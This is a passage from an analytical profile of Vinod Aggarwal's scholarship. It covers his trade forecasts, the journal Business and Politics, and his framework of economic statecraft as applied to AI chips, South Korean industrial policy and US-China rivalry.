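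Aggarwal thought any free trade area that included China would be "dead on arrival in Congress for the foreseeable future". He considered the free-trade coalition too weak to pass one. The US trade deficit with China had grown from $33.8 billion in 1995 to more than $201 billion in 2005, and senators were threatening a tariff of 27.5 percent on all Chinese goods.

He also doubted that APEC could manage the negotiation. In 1997 its members had tried to open nine sectors as a package, but Japan and others objected to including farm, forestry and fish products, and the package ended up at the WTO. He also did not accept that the free trade area could replace a Doha agreement, because the United States wanted access to farm markets in the EU and industrial markets in Brazil and India, and none of the three belongs to APEC. Charles Morrison, who wrote the study's overview, and most of the study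 team agreed that the proposal was not politically feasible. Morrison was not an entirely independent judge, since he and Aggarwal had edited a book on APEC together.

APEC's leaders nevertheless agreed in November 2006 to "seriously consider" the idea, as Bergsten (2007) recalled in *Toward a Free Trade Area of the Asia Pacific*, and the Bush administration was still promoting it a year later. This did not revive the Doha Round. At the end of 2009, the WTO's director-general did not plan to put Doha on the agenda of a ministerial meeting, according to a post on the Berkeley center's blog.

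Twenty years on, the free trade area is still a long-term vision. In a November 2026 interview with the Shanghai news outlet 上观新闻 (*和合共生｜APEC观察*), Liu Aming of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences recommended working toward it through existing agreements, such as RCEP and the TPP's successor, without waiting for a single treaty.

Aggarwal was right about the outcome, although Congress never had an agreement to reject. He may have overemphasized China, since the United States also abandoned the TPP, which did not include China. The weakness of the free-trade coalition, which he also cited, probably explains more than the trade deficit does. He also expected Washington to prefer bilateral deals with richer partners such as South Korea and Japan, and an agreement with South Korea took effect in 2012.

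### The 2009 forecast on "Fortress Asia"

During the recession of 2009, many observers had the opposite worry, that Asian countries would form a bloc and shut others out. Asian countries had signed 56 free trade agreements by that August, up from three in 2000, and 57 percent of Asia's trade was within the region. Ganeshan Wignaraja, an economist at the Asian Development Bank, told Time that Asia would become a free trade zone like NAFTA within ten years. Aggarwal told the magazine that the idea of a coming "Fortress Asia" was "really not correct". Time cited his remark as an example of the view that political and economic rivalries stood in the way of a true bloc.

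Wignaraja was nearly right about the agreement. RCEP took effect in January 2022, slightly later than he forecast, and the rivalries did not stop China, Japan and South Korea from joining. But it is hardly a closed bloc. Australia and New Zealand were members from the start, and in September 2026 RCEP began the process to admit Hong Kong, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Chile, as the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 reported in *RCEP正式啟動香港等經濟體加入程序* (2026).

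Aggarwal was right that the region would not close itself off, but he seems to have underestimated how far it would integrate. He now expects supply chains to split, with an Asian one around China and ASEAN and perhaps a North American one. The Asian chain would be closer to a bloc than what he foresaw in 2009, though he blames American policy for much of the split.

### *Business and Politics*

The first issue of *Business and Politics* appeared in 1999. Aggarwal explained in his *Editorial* (1999) that no single scholarly journal covered the link between corporate strategy and public policy. He and others who taught the subject also had too few good cases to use in class, especially with MBA students. The journal would therefore publish research articles, teaching cases, and commentaries for general readers.

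Aggarwal's MBA teaching covers both market and nonmarket strategy. He told Kim that he tells students who want protection from imports to "scream" about national security or jobs and, if that fails, about both. His *Winning in Asia* books also combine both kinds of strategy and let readers compare how companies from different home countries approached the same region.

The journal began as a small operation. Berkeley colleagues helped with money and office space, and the study center's staff and graduate students did much of the routine work. Aggarwal was editor-in-chief, and Emerson Tiller, the first editor, oversaw the review of articles. The associate editors included John Ravenhill, who later wrote with Aggarwal against single-industry trade deals, and Cédric Dupont, who had reviewed *Debt Games* two years earlier.

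Some people had warned Aggarwal that the field was too crowded to interest a publisher, but Carfax, part of Taylor & Francis, took the journal on. It later moved to the Berkeley Electronic Press and then to De Gruyter, whose name is on the cover of *Business and Politics* (2013). In EconPapers, an index of economics journals, De Gruyter's run of *Business and Politics* ends with the last issue of 2016, so Cambridge University Press, the current publisher, presumably took over in 2017.

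Cambridge publishes *Business and Politics* on behalf of Aggarwal, its "manager and owner", according to the journal's *About this journal* page. This is unusual, since most academic journals belong to a publisher, a university or a scholarly society. The arrangement has probably helped the journal survive several changes of publisher, but it has also kept the same person in charge for more than 25 years.

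*Business and Politics* now comes out four times a year and is free to read online. It covers lobbying, regulation, trade, industrial policy and nonmarket strategy. A 2025 special issue was about middle powers. The second issue of 2026 includes an article on how concentrated economic power affects democracy and another on how the Canadian pipeline company TC Energy used investor–state arbitration, in which companies bring claims against governments.

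Cambridge, which publishes *Business and Politics*, calls it the "premier journal" on relations between firms and public institutions. Its listing in ERIH PLUS, a European index, is better evidence of its standing. The index approved it in 2015 as a peer-reviewed journal with a scholarly editorial board. Because ERIH PLUS sets minimum standards and does not rank journals, the approval shows that the journal is a properly run academic publication but not how influential it is.

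## The turn to technology and economic statecraft

Early in his career, Aggarwal wrote about governments that protected cotton mills. Since about 2018 he has mostly written about governments that intervene in markets to gain or keep a lead in semiconductors, artificial intelligence (AI) and other technologies with military uses. These governments use many of the same tools, but their main aim is now to compete with a rival state.

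### From murky protectionism to new economic statecraft

After the 2008 financial crisis, many governments helped their own firms, including banks, in ways that were harder to see than tariffs. Economists called this "murky protectionism". Aggarwal and the trade economist Simon Evenett wrote about it in a 2013 article on the weakening of the WTO.

In 2018 he and Andrew Reddie, also at Berkeley, organized a project on how governments promote their cybersecurity industries. In *Comparative industrial policy and cybersecurity* (2018), they set out to learn why governments in the United States, Europe and East Asia did this, what measures they used, what drove their choices, and what conflicts would follow. The usual economic argument for intervention is that companies tend to spend too little on security, because an attack can spread to their customers and they bear only part of the cost of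 a breach. In their case study of the United States, Aggarwal and Reddie expected substantial public investment to continue because of such market failures. The federal government already bought services from American firms and had set up In-Q-Tel, a venture capital fund that invests for the intelligence agencies. In Defense One's *The US Needs an Industrial Policy for Cybersecurity* (2019), they argued that it could do much more.

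Their later work is mostly about the conflicts that arise when several governments promote the same industry. Political scientists had generally used "economic statecraft" for sanctions and foreign aid, with which one government punishes or rewards another to change its behavior. In *New Economic Statecraft* (2020), Aggarwal and Reddie extended the term to other economic policies, including industrial policy and rules on trade and investment. A government can use these tools without demanding anything of its rival. An export control meant to preserve a technological lead has no natural end, unlike a sanction, which is supposed to end when the target gives in.

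The idea had precedents. Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a state could use another's dependence on its trade as leverage. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield argued in 1993 that trade with an adversary can endanger a state by making the adversary stronger. Aggarwal and Reddie's main contribution was to connect these arguments to the study of industrial policy and apply them to new technologies.

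In 2021 they edited a special issue of World Trade Review, *Economic Statecraft and Global Trade in the 21st Century*. In the opening article, they drew on Aggarwal's research on textiles to consider whether the WTO or some new regime could restrain these practices. The difficulty of negotiating many separate deals had been one of the motives behind the 1961 cotton rules, and they thought it might also create a demand for common rules on technology and investment. They were less sure who would establish such rules, since the United States no longer dominated as it had in 1961, and it and China seemed more likely to build rival institutions.

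### Three classes of measure and five factors

In *New economic statecraft and global technology conflicts*, Aggarwal and Reddie (2025) sort government measures by how they work. At-the-border measures, such as tariffs, export bans and the screening of foreign investment, block or filter what enters or leaves a country. Behind-the-border measures build up capacity at home through subsidies, government purchasing, research funding or training. These measures count as statecraft only if the government has an explicit strategic purpose. Governments use beyond-the-border measures to try to shape rules or conduct abroad, for instance by signing trade agreements, promoting technical standards or applying their own laws to foreigners. Companies around the world, for example, changed their practices to comply with the European Union's data-protection law.

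The authors then describe five factors that affect how much governments intervene and by what means.

Market conditions include barriers to entry, the number of competitors and the security of supply. The authors expect little strategic intervention when new firms can enter easily, many firms already compete and supplies are secure. A government that is vulnerable on even one of these will probably use a wide range of measures to support its firms.

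Domestic politics affects whether a government can carry a policy through. A "strong" state, in their sense, has capable agencies and can resist lobbying, so it can follow a long-term strategy. A weak state is more likely to protect an uncompetitive industry or leave a powerful one unregulated. Companies that profit from trade with the rival country will resist restrictions unless the government compensates them, for example with subsidies for moving production home.

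The most important feature of a technology is whether it is dual-use. A government that cannot tell a rival's civilian research from its military research tends to assume the worst and restrict exports. Drawing on the political scientist Daniel Drezner, the authors also expect governments to be closely involved where the initial investment is huge, as with chip factories, and to leave cheap technologies, such as mobile apps, to the market until some harm calls for regulation. When a technology's benefits spread across borders, a government may stay open because it gains more from foreign advances that way.

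International regimes mostly affect how governments intervene. Where the rules are strong, as in trade in goods, governments look for exceptions or switch to domestic measures that the rules allow. They act alone or in small coalitions where the rules are weak, as in cyberspace. The authors repeat Aggarwal's distinction between meta-regime and regime, but their predictions do not depend on it.

The last factor is the distribution of power. The authors expect a dominant state that feels secure, as the United States did in the 1990s, to favor openness. When a rising state threatens to overtake it, they expect security to outweigh economic gain more often for the two rivals and for smaller states that have to deal with them.

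### Advanced AI chips

The United States has used all three classes of measure on the chips that companies need to train and run AI models. The government can refuse to license an American company's export of such a chip to China, which is an at-the-border measure. But a chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer never crosses the American border. The foreign direct product rule, a beyond-the-border measure, therefore extends US export controls to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. It works only while foreign producers cannot easily do without that technology.

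The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is the main behind-the-border measure. It provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion in subsidies for new factories, along with a 25 percent tax credit, according to the political scientist Linda Weiss in *Reviving Economic Statecraft for National Security* (American Affairs). *Putting Biden's "New Economic Statecraft" in Context* (Aggarwal and Reddie, 2023) gives a figure of $280 billion, which is the ten-year total for the whole act. Most of that total was for research, commercialization and training, and Congress still had to appropriate much of it.

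The five factors apply to American policy on these chips roughly as follows.

| Factor | Situation for advanced AI chips | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market conditions | Very high fixed costs, few producers, dependence on factories abroad | Subsidies for domestic production |
| Domestic politics | Divided authority in Washington, and chipmakers that want Chinese customers | Weak or inconsistent controls |
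| Technology | Both civilian and military uses | Strict export controls |
| International regimes | No specific WTO rule against export bans, but limits on export subsidies | Controls agreed with allies outside the WTO, and subsidies presented as domestic policy |
| Distribution of power | China is catching up | More intervention of every kind |

Most of this fits what happened. The United States restricted exports, persuaded the Netherlands to limit sales of chipmaking equipment, and subsidized factories at home. Domestic politics is the exception. Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm lobbied for months against restrictions on sales to China, and in 2023 Aggarwal and Reddie described the US government as fragmented and prone to lobbying. Judging by that factor alone, the companies should have succeeded. Rivalry with China evidently mattered more, but the framework offers no way to predict which factor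 will prevail when they conflict.

### What the framework can predict

Aggarwal and Reddie admit that their classes overlap, and they recommend classifying a measure by its primary mechanism. One of their examples is China's use of food inspections to punish countries that have displeased it. The inspections are domestic health regulation, but they also stop goods at the border and send a message abroad. The CHIPS Act is a similar case, because companies that accept its subsidies must accept limits on expanding advanced chipmaking in China. The overlap is a fairly minor problem, since an analyst can describe all the effects of a measure even if its label is debatable.

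A more serious problem is that the factors affect one another. The authors say that rivalry between great powers makes dual-use technology more important and can weaken international regimes. An analyst who finds that three factors favor intervention may therefore be counting the same rivalry three times. The authors also do not weight the factors or give a rule for combining them. In *Debt Games*, by contrast, Aggarwal derived a predicted outcome for each negotiation and counted how often he was right.

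The framework is most useful for comparing cases. It implies that governments will intervene more in chips than in mobile apps, and more in a period of rivalry than in the 1990s. These predictions seem right, but they were fairly easy to make by 2025. The framework is much less useful for predicting when a government will act or how strict a particular control will be. A harder test would be to rate a set of emerging technologies on the five factors now, and check in several years which ones governments have restricted or subsidized.

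### Middle powers and South Korea's localization policy

The 2025 article introduces a special issue of *Business and Politics* on middle powers, also the subject of Aggarwal and Kenney's *Great Power Competition and Middle Power Strategies* (2023), a collection on economic statecraft in the Asia-Pacific. Articles in the special issue show that states under similar pressure can respond differently. In the space industry, Taiwan has relied on state-led manufacturing and closer ties with American companies, while Thailand has sought partners in Europe, the United States and China. South Korea faces what Chung-in Moon and Wonho Yeon call a "sandwich dilemma". It has reason to side with the United States, which has better technology, but China is its largest trading partner and the main market for its chipmakers.

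Min Gyo Koo's contribution is about South Korea's attempt to replace certain imports with domestic goods, a policy he thinks went badly. In the summer of 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three materials used to make semiconductors and displays. Japanese producers held 70 to 90 percent of the world market for these materials. Japan cited its security interests, but the background to the dispute was a South Korean Supreme Court ruling on compensation for wartime forced labor. In response to the controls, President Moon Jae-in's government chose 100 materials, parts and types of equipment to produce domestically, later expanded the list to 150, and budgeted 7.1 trillion won (about $5.4 billion) for 2020–22.

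Koo objects that the government set no clear benchmarks for success or end date for its support. Between 2019 and 2021, the number of "zombie" companies in these industries, whose profits did not cover their financing costs, doubled. Some of the apparent gains were also misleading. South Korea bought less photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical used in chipmaking, directly from Japan, but it bought over ten times as much from a Japanese company's subsidiary in Belgium. Japan's share of imported materials, parts and equipment fell, but the value of those imports from Japan rose from $32.9 billion to $39.3 billion over the same two years, mainly because the semiconductor industry was booming.

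Two years is a short time to judge an industrial policy, and the pandemic may account for some of the zombie companies, but later reporting supports Koo's doubts. Five years after the government passed a special law for the policy, South Korea's robotics, vehicle and display industries still depended heavily on Japan and China for core technologies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea's Future Industries Still Rely on Foreign Key Components*.

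Aggarwal and Reddie's framework explains why South Korea intervened, since the country depended on a few foreign suppliers for essential materials, but it explains less well why the policy disappointed. They describe South Korea as a relatively strong state, and Koo agrees that the industry ministry was competent. He attributes the disappointing results to the president's office, which took control and left the ministry little room to correct mistakes. A state can evidently be strong enough to resist companies while its agencies are too weak to resist political leaders, and the framework would be more useful if it separated these two kinds of strength.

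### Statecraft or industrial policy

Weiss had written for Aggarwal and Reddie's 2021 special issue. In *Re-emergence of Great Power Conflict and US Economic Statecraft* (2021), she argued that American technology policy is closer to statecraft than to industrial policy, because it centered on defense and related agencies and aimed to preserve military primacy. In her American Affairs essay, she applied the argument to the CHIPS Act, although the Commerce Department runs that program. She pointed out that Republican opponents supported the act only after a closed-door security briefing, that leading chipmakers opposed the restrictions on China, and that manufacturing is only a marginal part of the program.

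The briefing is good evidence that security concerns helped pass the act. The chipmakers' opposition is weaker evidence, since they were fighting limits on their sales, not subsidies for their factories. Manufacturing also does not seem marginal, since $39 billion of the $52.7 billion goes to building factories.

Aggarwal and Reddie treat industrial policy as one of the tools of economic statecraft, so they don't have to choose between the two labels. The choice still affects how one judges the results. If the CHIPS Act is industrial policy, the test is whether the new factories can eventually compete without help, whereas if it is statecraft, an expensive factory might be worth keeping as insurance against losing access to Taiwan's.

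Aggarwal prefers the term "industrial policy" in *Governing Growth* (Oxford University Press), his history of American practice with Marco Di Tommaso, an economist at the University of Bologna. Di Tommaso and Aggarwal (2026) argue that the US government has been essential to industrialization since Alexander Hamilton's plan for manufacturing in the 1790s. They cover the period up to the crisis of the 1970s, then the turn toward free markets under Ronald Reagan, a period in which they find a wide gap between free-trade rhetoric and protectionist practice. The last part compares Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

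Weiss, by contrast, says that Washington had little enthusiasm for industrial policy throughout the Cold War but excelled at statecraft. The disagreement is largely about definitions. Defense and space agencies paid for much of the early work on the internet and GPS, which Weiss would count as statecraft and Aggarwal and Reddie describe as "covert industrial policy". Aggarwal and Reddie's broader definition makes it easier to see how much the government did. But if it covers nearly everything a government does for an industry, the finding that the United States has always had an industrial policy is not very surprising.

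*The Oxford Handbook of Geoeconomics and Economic Statecraft* (2025), which Aggarwal edited with Tai Ming Cheung, is broader still. Geoeconomics is the use of economic means to gain power over other states or security against them. According to IGCC, the book covers concepts, research methods, policy tools, national security and particular regions in turn. It includes older tools, such as sanctions and foreign aid, alongside newer ones, such as industrial policy, trade and investment.

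### Views on US–China rivalry and AI

In August 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to report some of their investments in Chinese semiconductors, AI and quantum computing, and prohibited others. Aggarwal and Reddie commented that economic statecraft was "here to stay" and that it was naive to expect all of it to fail. But they thought the United States was "arguably uniquely ill suited" to it, because authority is divided among many agencies, firms lobby hard, and technology companies need the Chinese market.

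They used Sematech as a warning. The U.S. government and American chipmakers created this consortium in 1987 to catch up with Japan. The industry recovered, but economists still dispute how much Sematech contributed. Its members quarreled over how competitors should cooperate, and a $1 million entry fee kept out smaller firms. By 1996 Japanese companies had joined the consortium.

Aggarwal and Reddie also expected retaliation and trouble with allies. China had recently banned memory chips made by the American company Micron from some important systems. Samsung and SK hynix, both from South Korea, stood to take over Micron's sales, although Washington had asked that they not do so. The ban was less harmful to China because Korean chips were available. Governments also struggle to stop helping an industry once they have started, since companies want as much support as they can get for as long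 as possible.

Both authors worry that firms will use national security as an excuse for protection. They recall that in the 1950s the American textile industry claimed woolen blankets were essential protection against nuclear radiation. Aggarwal told Kim in April 2026 that he and his collaborators were looking for a way to define in advance which industries are truly vital to security. Otherwise, he said, governments end up protecting "sunset industries instead of sunrise industries". Dual use is an obvious criterion but probably too broad, because almost all technologies have some military potential, as he and Reddie acknowledge.

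In the same interview he blamed both American parties for the decline of the trading order, because Trump ignored WTO rules and Biden did not join the TPP's successor. He also thought that "friend-shoring", or moving production to trusted countries, had become a less clear strategy because the United States had also "gone after" Canada, Mexico and Europe. Companies cannot easily plan a factory abroad if they don't know whether they can sell its products in the United States.

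Aggarwal told Kim that AI might be a more fundamental challenge than trade because it threatens many white-collar jobs. He expected entry-level work in law, consulting and software to shrink, and said that computer science enrollments at Berkeley were already falling. The enrollments are weak evidence of this, since they reflect students' expectations rather than employers' decisions. He also said that Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could not find enough skilled workers for their new plants in Texas and Arizona, which suggests that retraining may be as much of a problem as the number of jobs.

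Aggarwal favored something like Europe's active labor market policies, which support people and maintain their healthcare while they move into new work. In his view, the United States did too little of this for steel and textile workers, and Trump built a coalition against free trade partly on their insecurity. If the government handles AI no better, he expects more lobbying for protection and more political instability.
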